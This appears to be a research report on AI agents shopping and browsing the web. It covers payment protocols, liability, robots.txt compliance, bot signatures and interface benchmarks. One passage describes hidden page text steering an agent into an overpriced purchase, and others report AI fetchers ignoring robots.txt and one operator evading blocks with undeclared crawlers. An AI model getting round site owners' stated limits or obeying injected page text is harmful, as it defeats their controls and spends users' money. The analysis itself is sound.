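
The payer's identity is clearest with cards, because a bank normally verifies who a customer is before issuing one. The card network separately vets the agent's developer. The shop doesn't itself need to identify whoever is running the agent. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) relies on the issuer of the card or digital credential, or on the agent's provider, to identify the user.

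A payer using x402 needs only a funded wallet, and Polygon counts the lack of any sign-up or contract as an advantage. The exchange that sold the agent's runner the stablecoins may well have checked an identity document, but the shop doesn't receive that information. *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, from ASPERN, a small tracker of agent payments, lists 39,843 addresses that have ever paid and links 584 of them, about 1.5%, to a known agent.

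A stablecoin issuer can freeze the coins held at an address, wherever that address is used. USDC's issuer, Circle, already has this power, and the US GENIUS Act of 2025 requires licensed issuers to be able to carry out lawful freezing orders. Freezing an address keeps the remaining money there, but it doesn't return the runner's $112.

### Who bears the loss

Suppose the agent buys size 9 by mistake, within the $120 limit. The shop delivered what the agent ordered, so the usual grounds for a card dispute, such as goods that never arrived, don't apply. The runner also can't escape the contract merely because software placed the order. US law has recognised contracts made by electronic agents since 2000, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person. In the EU, consumers can return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. In the US, returns usually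 depend on the shop's policy. A runner who can't return the shoes bears the loss unless the agent's provider agrees to cover it.

Liability for a $140 purchase is harder to settle. US law caps a credit-card holder's loss from unauthorised use at $50, but the cap doesn't apply if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority, or if the cardholder benefited. Lawmakers wrote this definition of unauthorised use with people in mind. The runner authorised the agent to buy shoes, but not at that price, so a bank could argue either way. Under AP2, the credential provider should have refused the payment, and the records would help show that it didn't.

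Under card-network rules, the shop usually bears the loss from a fraudulent online purchase. If the bank carried out an extra check on the cardholder, the loss often moves to the bank. An agent shopping overnight can't complete a check that requires the cardholder's fingerprint, so shops have a strong reason to want signed proof of consent. AP2 also lets a shop or bank require the cardholder to return and approve the purchase.

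The same proof can work against the runner. If hidden text on a web page leads the agent to buy an overpriced pair for $119, every check may pass, and the shop will have a signed record that the runner authorised the purchase.

Neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent determines who is liable for a disputed payment. AP2 is meant to supply evidence that helps card networks assign liability, but its scope excludes the dispute process and how long records must be kept. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent draft calls liability in disputes "ambiguous" and also excludes dispute resolution. Existing consumer law and card rules therefore still govern these disputes.

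EU payment rules also complicate purchases made while the user is absent. For most online payments, the bank must check two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and link the approval to a specific amount and payee, but an open mandate may include only a maximum price and several possible shops. Some payments are exempt, including some that a shop initiates under an earlier agreement, but Mastercard's draft does not claim that its mandates comply.

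With x402, the runner has no bank to ask for a refund. Consumer law may still give the runner a claim against the shop, but the claim is hard to pursue starting from a wallet address.

### Launches and actual use

Payment firms have announced agent products faster than merchants have adopted them. Mastercard launched a service for payments between agents in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026), and Visa released a new version of its agent wallet in November. But PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported in late October that merchants and payment processors were still preparing for purchases with payment tokens. Product launches and lists of supporting firms are therefore poor evidence of how much agents buy by card.

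Blockchain payments are easier to count because the ledger is public. *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted about 138.5 million x402 transactions on Base by the end of September 2026. FintecDaily, drawing on the same research, gives more than 165 million across all blockchains, worth over $50 million. The average payment was about 30 cents, and 87% were for ten cents or less. The largest category was payment for the use of AI models, followed by data and search services. Visa's cards carry more than $13 trillion a year, so they handle the total recorded value of x402 payments in about two minutes.

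Even these figures may overstate how many agents are shopping. The ledger shows that an address paid, but an ordinary script can use x402 as easily as an AI agent can. ASPERN attributes 87% of the agent payments it tracks to 446 addresses, and about half of all paying addresses paid only once. x402intel, another small tracker, could tie only $32,900 of payments on Base over 30 days to sellers in its catalogue (*What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?*, 2026). It also cites a third-party figure of $1.24 million handled by facilitators. The lower figure is a minimum because it excludes sellers that x402intel couldn't identify, but even the higher one is small for a payment system. Agents, or at least programs, are paying tiny amounts for data and computing, but there is much less evidence that they are buying consumer goods.

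## How websites address agents and recognise them

An agent can buy shoes only from a shop whose website will serve it, and site owners increasingly treat software differently from people. Different standards let owners describe a site's content or functions in a form that software can read, state how they want automated visitors to behave, verify where a visitor comes from, or set a price for a page.

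Most of these standards were first designed for crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk to build a search index or a training set. An agent usually visits because a person has just asked for something. OpenAI runs a separate program for each purpose: GPTBot collects training data, OAI-SearchBot builds a search index, and ChatGPT-User loads a page when a user's question requires it. Calvano (2025) notes in *AI Bots and Robots.txt* that Anthropic divides its programs in the same way. Page fetchers such as ChatGPT-User mostly read pages and don't act on them, but they are the closest thing to agents in most published measurements.

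### Describing a site to software

Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched schema.org in 2011 as a shared vocabulary for labelling facts in a page's code. A shoe shop can label 112 as a price, USD as its currency and a pair as in stock, so a program doesn't have to guess from the layout. In 2024 the developer Jeremy Howard proposed llms.txt, a text file with a short summary of a site and links to the pages a language model is most likely to need. Few AI systems seem to read it. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that 97% of llms.txt files get no AI requests.

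NLWeb, which Microsoft introduced in 2025, lets an agent ask a site a question in ordinary language and get back matching items with schema.org labels. An NLWeb site also works as an MCP server, so any MCP client can query it. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) classes NLWeb as a layer for finding information and argues that the web needs an equivalent for taking actions.

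Engineers at Google and Microsoft are developing one candidate, WebMCP, which lets a web page offer its own functions as tools to an agent in the same browser. Following the format in specification.website's *WebMCP*, an airline's search page could register a tool like this:

```js
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "search_flights",
  description: "Find flights by route and date",
  inputSchema: {
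    type: "object",
    properties: {
      from: {type: "string"},
      to: {type: "string"},
      date: {type: "string"}
    },
    required: ["from", "to", "date"]
  },
  execute: async ({from, to, date}) => searchFlights(from, to, date)
});
```

The tool works like one on an MCP server, except that the user's browser runs the airline's search code. The agent doesn't need to use the calendar.

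MCP Playground Online, a vendor's blog, points out that WebMCP needs no separate server or OAuth approval, because the page is already open in the user's browser. That makes it easy to add, but it also removes a place to check calls. A WebMCP call stays inside the browser, so a gateway can inspect at most the ordinary web traffic that follows.

Chrome for Developers (2026) describes WebMCP as a proposed standard, and Google is testing it with participating sites in Chrome versions 149 to 156. The makers of Firefox and Safari haven't committed to it. Web Platform DX's *document.modelContext* records a negative position from at least one browser vendor and says the current design is very unlikely to be supported by all the main browsers.

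### Asking software to stay out

A robots.txt file is a list of requests to automated visitors, which a site publishes at a fixed address. Martijn Koster devised the format in 1994, and the IETF published it as RFC 9309 in 2022. A shop that wants to appear in search results but not in training data might use this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
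Allow: /
```

In the first two lines, the owner asks GPTBot to stay off the whole site. The other three apply to every other automated visitor and leave the site open. The `Content-Signal` line is an extension that Cloudflare introduced in 2025, and here it permits use in search but not in training. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, announced another field that Cloudflare began testing in July 2026. It specifies how much a visitor may keep: nothing, an excerpt with a link, or the full content.

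RFC 9309 states that robots.txt rules are not a form of access authorisation. Unless the site owner also blocks GPTBot by other means, the server will send it any page it requests, including pages the rules disallow.

An IETF working group is trying to agree on standard terms for such wishes, so that "no training" means the same thing on every site. Progress has been slow. According to IETF meeting notes, an earlier final review ended without consensus, and the chairs now want a minimal version without the most contentious terms. The group's target was August 2026, but that month's draft, Keller and Thomson's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026), still opens with a notice that its contents do not reflect consensus. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page lists a companion draft on attaching preferences to web content as expired. The group does not plan any technical enforcement.

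In the EU, a website's objection to AI training has some legal force. Copyright law there allows text and data mining of lawfully accessible content unless the rightholder has reserved that use, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect such reservations. Courts haven't settled what form a reservation must take. A Dutch court found that a robots.txt file was insufficient when it excluded only certain AI crawlers. These rules concern copying content for analysis or training, so they do little to help websites restrict agents that carry out tasks such as booking a flight.

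A website's opt-out from AI training may not reflect its owner's wishes. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) checked 3.4 million websites in five European countries and found that between 0.70% (Germany) and 3.82% (the Czech Republic) opted out. A single e-commerce platform, Shoptet, produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs through a default setting. Such defaults covered 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, while settings that owners had to switch on covered at most 2.1%. Most of the gap between the Czech and German rates therefore reflects a software default, and owners' preferences remain largely unknown.

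The true rates are probably higher, because Lawenda took the lists of sites from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which omits sites that block its crawler. A random sample from the Slovak registry showed that the Slovak list missed about a third of the opt-outs.

### Who follows robots.txt

The most recent compliance figures come from TollBit, which sells tools for charging bots and so has an interest in showing that bots ignore robots.txt. PPC Land reports that in TollBit's study of the first half of 2026, about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached pages that European sites had marked as off limits. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the sites that had named them. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bots' requests in the second quarter of 2025 went against robots.txt, up from 3.3% at the end of 2024. The 2026 study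 counts fetchers and the 2025 study counts requests, so comparing them doesn't show whether compliance has worsened since mid-2025.

Part of the dispute is over whether robots.txt applies to agents at all. TollBit counts any request to a disallowed page as a bypass. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person asked for the page, and Perplexity and Google take a similar view of their own fetchers. Anthropic says all three of its programs follow robots.txt. The argument for an exemption is that browsers have never consulted robots.txt, and an agent that loads one page for one person does the same job as a browser. Site owners can reply that the person never sees the page or its advertisements, and that an agent may load far more pages than a person would.

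A lack of recorded violations can also be misleading, because a program can't break a rule if no file mentions it. Only 9% of European sites disallow Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. TollBit also counts only the fetchers it can identify. According to *terms.txt* (2026), Cloudflare found in August 2025 that Perplexity was fetching pages through undeclared programs and changing networks after sites had disallowed its declared crawler.

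Academic studies also find patchy compliance. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) found that most crawlers for third-party AI assistants never fetched robots.txt. The evidence review in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) includes a study in which bots obeyed stricter rules less often, so compliance may be weakest where site owners most want it.

### Proving who is calling

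A site can refuse visitors instead of asking them to stay away, but first it has to recognise them. Programs usually identify themselves in a `User-Agent` line, which any other program can copy. Operators may also publish lists of their network addresses, but cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers. Web Bot Auth instead identifies automated visitors by their digital signatures, using RFC 9421, a general IETF standard for signing web requests.

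The current draft is Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. If TripPlanner, the imaginary client from the MCP example, visited the airline's website, the process would work like this:

1. TripPlanner's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
2. The agent's software signs each request with the private key.
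3. The airline's server reads the operator's address from the request, fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can store the public key for later requests.
4. The airline applies its own policy. It might answer the request, limit TripPlanner to a hundred searches a minute, or refuse.

The signed request could look like this, with line breaks added for readability:

```http
GET /flights/boston-charlotte HTTP/1.1
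Host: www.airline.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://tripplanner.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="sig");
  created=1796428800;expires=1796429100;
  keyid="KEY-THUMBPRINT";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:SIGNATURE-BYTES:
```

`Signature-Agent` gives the website where the operator publishes its keys. `Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers (here, the airline's domain, the page and the operator's address) and makes it expire after five minutes.

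A valid signature proves that somebody holding a key published at that address signed the request. If the airline knows that the address belongs to TripPlanner, it can attribute the request to that company. The signature doesn't prove that TripPlanner is honest, since anyone can register a domain and publish a key there. It also doesn't identify the customer, or show that the customer authorised the request or that its purpose is lawful. Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individual people, for privacy reasons. If one TripPlanner customer misuses the agent, the airline can block TripPlanner or complain to it, but can't identify the customer from the signature.

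The draft also has technical gaps. A signature that covers only the airline's domain is valid for every page there until it expires, so somebody who copies it could reuse it until then. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. Unless the operator adds another check, the signature doesn't cover the body of the request, which often contains the contents of a form. The draft also provides no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can remove the key from its website, but sites with a stored copy will accept it until that copy expires.

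A site that requires signatures can turn away every program that isn't on its approved list, including one that falsely claims to be GPTBot. Robots.txt can't do this, because a crawler that ignores it still gets the page. Requiring signatures works best on a route that only software uses, such as an API. People's browsers don't sign their requests, so on an ordinary page the site still has to guess which unsigned visitors are human, and an agent in somebody's own browser can look much like its user. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is not evidence of evasion, or even of automation.

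A website can combine rules for agents with checks on their identity. Bandara and colleagues propose a file called agents.txt, with separate rules for personal agents, subscribers' agents and training crawlers. The server would enforce these rules according to the purpose declared in each request. A training crawler could declare a false purpose, so the site would still need to know whose declarations to trust. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a companion to the Web Bot Auth draft, would let operators publish their purpose and expected request rate, but these would also be the operators' own claims.

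Cloudflare already enforces such distinctions for the more than 20% of web domains behind its network. By default it blocks bots it hasn't verified, and each site owner chooses which kinds of verified bot to admit. Since 15 September 2026, new sites on the network have blocked training crawlers and agents by default on pages with advertisements. Cloudflare's "agent" category includes page fetchers and models that drive a browser. Owners can change the setting, but Cloudflare filters enough traffic to have considerable influence over where agents can go.

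Websites refused 23.8% of crawler requests outright in September 2026, according to SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's data.

Agents that identify themselves can lose access to websites. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues visited 555 merchants' sites with two programs that identified themselves as automated. Neither program could read the home page at 105 of the sites (18.9%), and among the 35 travel sites the figure was 43%. The declarations were unsigned and came from a little-known company, so a signed agent from an established operator might be let in more often. But an operator that expects refusal has a reason to make its agent look like an ordinary browser, and at least one retailer has gone to court over an agent that didn't identify itself.

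### Charging for pages

Publishers want payment partly because AI answers cost them visitors. *terms.txt* cites a study of search users who clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared, compared with 15% when none did. Cloudflare began testing a scheme called pay-per-crawl in July 2025. It uses status code 402, as x402 does, but Cloudflare handles the money:

1. A registered crawler sends a signed request for an article.
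2. The server replies with code 402 and a price, say one cent.
3. The crawler repeats the request with a header that accepts the price.
4. The server returns the article. Cloudflare bills the crawler's operator and passes the money to the publisher.

Cloudflare uses the signature to identify whom to bill. The scheme also depends on refusing access to crawlers that don't pay, because a crawler that can get the article free has no reason to pay.

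*Cloudflare tightens AI crawler controls for publishers* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Cloudflare moved from charging for each crawl to charging when an AI result uses the content, with You.com and Ceramic.ai as early partners. This brings payment closer to the value of an article, but a publisher can't observe which articles went into an answer and presumably has to rely on the AI company's records.

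There is little evidence on how much these schemes earn. TollBit reports that hits on its bot paywall rose by around 360% between the first and second quarters of 2025, but a hit means only that a bot was asked to pay.

### Official status and adoption

| Standard | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| schema.org | Labels content | Maintained through a W3C community group; not a W3C standard |
| llms.txt | Summarises a site | Informal proposal outside the IETF and W3C |
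| NLWeb | Answers questions about a site | Microsoft's open-source project; not a W3C or IETF standard |
| WebMCP | Offers a page's functions | Draft from a W3C community group, outside the W3C's standards track |
| robots.txt | States wishes | IETF Proposed Standard since 2022 |
| AI usage preferences | States wishes | IETF working-group draft without consensus |
| Content Signals | States wishes | Cloudflare's extension to robots.txt |
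| Web Bot Auth | Identifies the operator | IETF working-group draft, September 2026; the underlying RFC 9421 is a Proposed Standard |
| Pay-per-crawl | Sets a price | Commercial schemes; not a W3C or IETF standard |

The oldest standard for stating a website's wishes, robots.txt, is by far the most widespread. In April 2026 Cloudflare scanned the 200,000 most visited domains, leaving out those that agents would have no reason to visit, and found that 78% had a robots.txt file (*Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*). webhosting.today (2026) reports that in the same scan 4% used Content Signals, and fewer than 15 sites published either an MCP server card, which helps agents find a site's MCP server, or a machine-readable list of APIs.

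By August, Cloudflare's counts had risen to 554 sites with a server card and 672 with an API list, according to figures that LLMBase republished. WebMCP appeared on 2,853 sites, or about three for every hundred sites with a robots.txt file, although no browser had yet released it to all users. Some of this quick growth from almost nothing may come from platforms that switch on a feature for all their customers at once, as Shoptet did with its opt-outs.

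Scans of websites can't measure Web Bot Auth in the same way, because agents send the signatures in their requests and a site can check them without publishing anything that shows it does.

### How much web traffic comes from agents

Most published figures count all bots, or all AI bots, so agents' share has to be estimated. Automated programs made 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026, according to a Cloudflare figure reported by PPC Land. These programs include search engines, price scrapers and monitoring tools. Google accounted for 27.3% of bot traffic in September and OpenAI for 4.7%, according to SEOmator.

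AI bots are a much smaller group. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports TollBit's estimate of one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits in late 2025, up from one for every 200 at the start of that year. Agents are an even smaller group, but they are growing fast. The security firm HUMAN Security found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year (cited in Fortune, 2026). Training crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, and agents, scrapers and everything else made up the remaining third.

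Together, these figures suggest that identifiable agents made at most about 1% of visits in late 2025. The estimate is rough because TollBit and HUMAN Security monitor different sites and define their categories differently, and it excludes agents that sites mistook for people. The share is probably higher now, since page visits triggered by users' requests to AI systems grew more than fifteenfold during 2025.

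## The case that purpose-built interfaces make agents more capable

Few websites offer an interface built for agents, and several groups of researchers think this is a large part of why agents fail. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) argues that developers are solving the wrong problem when they train agents to use browsers and web APIs, which were made for human users and programmers. It proposes an "Agentic Web Interface" designed for agents from the start. *Building the Web for Agents* (2025) presents a framework with similar aims, and Bandara and colleagues propose redesigning the whole web for agents.

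Supporters differ over who should build these interfaces. Jiang and colleagues propose "Web Verbs", functions with fixed inputs and outputs. A site can supply a verb through its API, or someone else can package a sequence of clicks as a verb. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) proposes that agents find the undocumented APIs behind existing sites and share what they find. Dominic Farolino, one of WebMCP's developers, argued in August 2026 that the leading AI companies have settled on MCP for calling software and that their agents have more trouble operating the controls on a page.

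Proponents argue that purpose-built interfaces make agents more capable by reducing the number of steps where they can fail, cutting the irrelevant text they have to read, and giving them actions that pages made for people don't offer in a usable form.

### Fewer steps in which to fail

If each step succeeds 98% of the time, the chance that *n* steps all succeed is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 55% for 30 steps and 89% for six. An interface that replaced 30 clicks with six calls would cut the failure rate from 45% to 11% without any change to the model.

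This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task. In practice, an agent that opens the wrong month in a calendar can often see the mistake and go back. If it repairs a share *r* of its errors, the chance that a step goes wrong for good falls from 2% to 2% × (1 − *r*), and the advantage of a short route shrinks:

| Errors the agent repairs | 30 steps succeed | 6 steps succeed | Difference |
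|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 89% | 34 points |
| Half | 74% | 94% | 20 points |
| 80% | 89% | 98% | 9 points |
| 95% | 97% | 99% | 2 points |

Better models have the same effect. A model that gets 99.6% of steps right and never corrects a mistake matches the third row. But people also give better models longer tasks. At 99.6% per step, a task that takes 300 clicks succeeds only 30% of the time, while a version of the same task that takes 60 calls succeeds 79% of the time.

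Two other complications reduce the advantage of taking fewer steps. An agent that misreads the request will fail through any interface. A call can also be riskier than a click, because the model has to get several inputs right at once. If each call failed about 10% of the time, as often as the five clicks it replaced did together, the six calls would do no better than the 30 clicks.

### Less text to read

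A web page surrounds the useful facts with menus, advertisements and layout code, and a browsing agent has to read a new version after almost every step. Processing all this text costs money, and the irrelevant parts may also distract the model. *webMCP* (2025), a different proposal from the browser standard of the same name, adds a structured description of a page's controls. In its tests on shopping pages, the description cut text tokens from 3,228 to 692. Across all its tests, it saved 67.6% of text tokens but did not improve the quality score, which was 97.9% with the description and 98.8% without it.

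Removing too much from a web page can make it harder for agents to use. In *Web$hell*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that agents given only a page's cleaned-up text gathered information well but struggled to operate websites, because the cleaning often removed the buttons and input fields.

### Actions that pages don't offer in a usable form

Some tasks are easier to do with code than through a web page. In *Beyond Browsing*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked agents how many changes one user had made to a software project. The project's page listed everyone's changes together, with this user's far down the list. The browsing agent scrolled until it reached its 15-step limit, then answered that there were none. An agent using the API fetched the list and counted the user's entries in three lines of code.

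An API can also lack the right action. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, asked an agent to colour a map of countries by GDP, using bands of equal width, in two versions of the mapping program QGIS. In the older version, the agent had to work out eleven bands and assemble them through a long series of poorly documented calls. It failed after 33 turns and 662,000 input text tokens. The newer version has a single operation that takes the width of a band, and the same agent succeeded in 11 turns with 36,000 tokens.

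Wu and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison with two small models on 255 tasks, using four releases of each of six desktop programs. In every program, both models did better with the newest release than with the oldest. On QGIS, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 33% to 65%. The programs' developers made these improvements for human users and programmers, so an interface can help agents a good deal even if it wasn't built for them.

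### Four ways into the same shops

The most direct test of the whole argument comes from Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*. They built four simulated electronics shops with 4,421 product offers taken from real websites, and set 91 tasks, such as finding every offer for a particular processor, finding the cheapest suitable console, or completing a purchase. Four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4) attempted the tasks through four interfaces:

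- **HTML browsing.** The agent read a text outline of each ordinary page, clicked links and filled in forms. It did not use screenshots, which had made results worse in earlier tests.
- **Search over pre-crawled pages.** The researchers copied all four shops' pages into one search index in advance, and the agent searched the index without visiting the shops. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. To buy something, the agent called dedicated functions.
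- **MCP.** Each shop offered its own tools for searching, filling a basket and paying, with its own names and formats.
- **NLWeb.** All four shops answered the agent's questions in one shared vocabulary. Purchases went through MCP tools.

The main score, F1, gives partial credit. It combines precision, the share of the agent's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct answers that the agent found. If five offers match a request and the agent returns four, three of them correct, its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.6. Its F1 is then 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 ÷ (0.75 + 0.6), or 0.67. The completion rate gives no partial credit, so this answer would count as a failure.

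| Interface | F1 | Completion rate | Text tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML browsing | 0.67 | 57% | 241,136 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| Search over pre-crawled pages | 0.77 | 68% | 46,667 | $0.10 | 50 s |
| MCP | 0.75 | 62% | 139,569 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 0.76 | 64% | 71,214 | $0.10 | 53 s |

On average, all three alternatives beat browsing on every measure, and they reduced time and text tokens by more than they improved accuracy. NLWeb's shared vocabulary seems to have made little difference to accuracy, but its agents used about half as many text tokens as the MCP agents.

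But the best results came from searching copies of ordinary pages, which didn't require the shops to build a new search interface. This was partly because a single query covered all four shops, whereas the MCP and NLWeb agents had to query each shop separately. Much of the gain therefore didn't depend on interfaces built by the sites. Purchases are the exception, because a copy of a page can't take an order. Kim and colleagues' software also works without the site's help, using fixed rules to turn any live page into a list of facts and available actions. Their agent scored highest on all six of their benchmarks, at similar or lower cost than the alternatives.

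The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the interface from that of the search engine. The browsing agent used each shop's own free-text search box. The other three used indexes that match products by meaning, which can find a suitable item even when its description uses different words from the query. A shop could put the same search engine behind its ordinary search box, which might close some of the gap.

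Results varied with the type of task. Average F1 scores across the four models were:

| Task | HTML browsing | Pre-crawled search | MCP | NLWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a specific product | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Find a product from a vague description | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Find the cheapest suitable product | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Fill a basket or buy | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

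The purpose-built interfaces helped most when the request was precise. On vague requests, browsing beat both MCP and pre-crawled search, perhaps because an agent browsing a shop sees products it wouldn't have thought to search for. With GPT-5, browsing also had the highest completion rate on the cheapest-product tasks, at 75%. Each group has only 15 to 26 tasks, so one or two tasks can change the ranking. GPT-4.1, the oldest of the three OpenAI models, completed every basket and purchase task by browsing, while GPT-5 completed only 67% of them.

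Taking fewer steps explains only part of these results. The browsing agent averaged 23 steps and completed 57% of tasks, which implies a success rate of about 97.6% per step. The MCP and NLWeb agents typically made four to six search queries. At the same rate, even ten steps would give 78% completion, well above the 62% and 64% they achieved. Most of their remaining errors were probably errors of judgement. When Steiner and colleagues examined the wrong products that agents had returned through the three alternatives, about a quarter failed to meet a stated requirement, such as the amount of memory. Agents asked for compact keyboards often returned full-sized ones. A better interface delivers the product details in fewer steps, but the model still has to compare them with the request.

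### WebArena in 2024

Supporters of purpose-built interfaces still cite an older experiment by Song and colleagues. It used WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a map, a discussion forum and the software-development site GitLab. A GPT-4o agent that could only browse completed 14.8% of the tasks, one that could only call APIs completed 29.2%, and one that could do both completed 38.9%.

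Most of the difference came from sites with good APIs. On GitLab, which had 988 documented requests, success rose from 12.8% by browsing to 43.9% by API. On the shop's administration site, where the API was patchier, the API agent did slightly worse than the browsing agent (20.3% against 22.0%), but an agent with both reached 41.2%. One task there was to delete a product's negative reviews. The API had no way to delete reviews, so the combined agent found the product through the API and deleted the reviews on the web page.

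Song and colleagues judged that half of 100 sampled tasks were impossible through the APIs alone. When they added 13 requests to the forum's original 18, including one for voting on posts, the API agent's success rate on the forum doubled from 9.4% to 18.9%. Interface builders therefore have to anticipate which actions agents will need.

The API agent took only slightly fewer steps than the browsing agent, averaging 7.8 per task compared with 8.4, because it spent many of them looking up documentation, fixing its own errors and checking results. It also cost about $1.20 per task, twelve times as much as browsing, mainly because its instructions included long lists of available requests. The same overhead arises whenever a service offers far more tools than a task needs, so an interface has to be concise as well as complete.

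### Whether the gap has narrowed

Browsing has improved greatly since then. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives WebArena scores of 73.6% for its own browsing agent and 71.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. Both are nearly double the 38.9% that Song and colleagues achieved with browsing and APIs together, and close to the human score of 78.24% cited in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). Browsing now fails on about a quarter of the benchmark's tasks, down from 85%, so a better interface has much less room to improve the results.

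The published version of the shop experiment, which Steiner and colleagues presented in April 2026, kept only GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The alternatives to browsing still raised task completion by 11 points for these models, though both date from 2025.

The closest test from later in 2026 also favours purpose-built interfaces. In nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026), agents attempted 49 tasks on eight websites in August. Agents using WebMCP tools succeeded in 97% of attempts, compared with 84% to 94% for agents that read screenshots or the page's structure. They were also 3 to 11 times cheaper and 3 to 4 times faster. The difference in success rates compounds over a longer job. If ten such tasks had to succeed in a row, an agent with a 97% success rate would complete all ten 74% of the time, compared with 54% for an agent with a 94% success rate.

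nekuda is a company in the agent business, and an independent group should repeat the test before anyone relies on the exact figures. The published counts are also confusing: ten methods, 49 tasks and three attempts each would make 1,470 runs, but the summary reports 2,352.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern of modest gains in success and large reductions in token use. Their software examines an installed program and generates simple commands for agents, with no help from the program's maker. Across 368 tasks in eight programs, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 72.3% with these commands, compared with 68.5% through the programs' ordinary programming interfaces, and used about 73% fewer text tokens. Adding commands that combined several operations raised success to 74.5%. Each task counted as solved if any of three attempts worked, so success on a single attempt would be lower.

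Other desktop tests are harder to interpret. In *PPT-Eval* (2026), agents that edited PowerPoint slides through the screen succeeded 39% to 45% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 62% of the time by working through code and commands. But it used a general coding tool with written instructions for handling slides, rather than an interface built by the software's maker.

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the best screen agent scored 59.1% on 440 desktop tasks, while the best agent limited to ready-made commands scored 48.2%. When the researchers added missing commands, the command agent's score rose to 69.3%. They used the benchmark's own answer checks to find what was missing, so 69.3% shows what nearly complete coverage could achieve. An ordinary set of commands would probably do worse.

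Extra tools can even reduce success if a model chooses badly between them and the screen. In *ToolCUA*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this for five existing models. They trained their own agent to choose between the two, and it gained 3.9 points from the tools and needed 14.9 steps instead of 19.4.

The evidence suggests that the gap in success between using an API and using a screen has narrowed for the best models. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) reports that it shrank from one generation of Claude to the next, and that the strongest agents now do about as well through a screen as through an API. The API's savings in time and money have lasted better, and agents can sometimes use them to succeed more often. If an agent can search for a flight at a third of the price, it can search three times for the same money and compare the answers.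 It can't safely repeat a purchase in the same way, because it may buy a second ticket.

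## The case that general-purpose tools are enough

Sceptics of purpose-built interfaces think that a capable model can manage with a command line and a screen.

Part of their case is that models were trained on decades of manuals, tutorials and source code that use the command line, whereas MCP-style tool descriptions are recent and much rarer. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, credit this argument to Steinberger, the developer of the agent OpenClaw. An agent that encounters an unfamiliar program can run it with `--help` and read the instructions.

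*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) appeals to the "bitter lesson", the AI researcher Richard Sutton's argument that general methods tend to overtake hand-built ones. On this view, hand-written lists of tools mainly help weak models, and stronger models will do better with flexible access.

Tool descriptions also cost money. A language model retains nothing between requests, so the scaffolding must resend the tool list with each one. GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, has an official MCP server with 44 tools. If a task takes 20 exchanges with the model, a typical scaffolding sends all 44 descriptions 20 times. An agent with a command line needs only a description of the command line, however many programs it runs. Model providers often discount repeated text by about 90%, but the list still takes up space in the model's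 context.

Long tool lists can reduce success too. In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) normally showed Gemini 2.5 Pro only the tools for the program it was using. When they showed the model all 158 tools in their benchmark at once, its success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%.

### How well agents now operate a screen

Computer use, the sceptics' other general-purpose tool, has improved quickly. OSWorld tests agents on 369 desktop tasks, such as editing spreadsheets and changing settings. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the benchmark team's results, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on a corrected version of the benchmark in August. The best complete agent system reached 90.2%. The human score is 72.4%, according to gentic.news.

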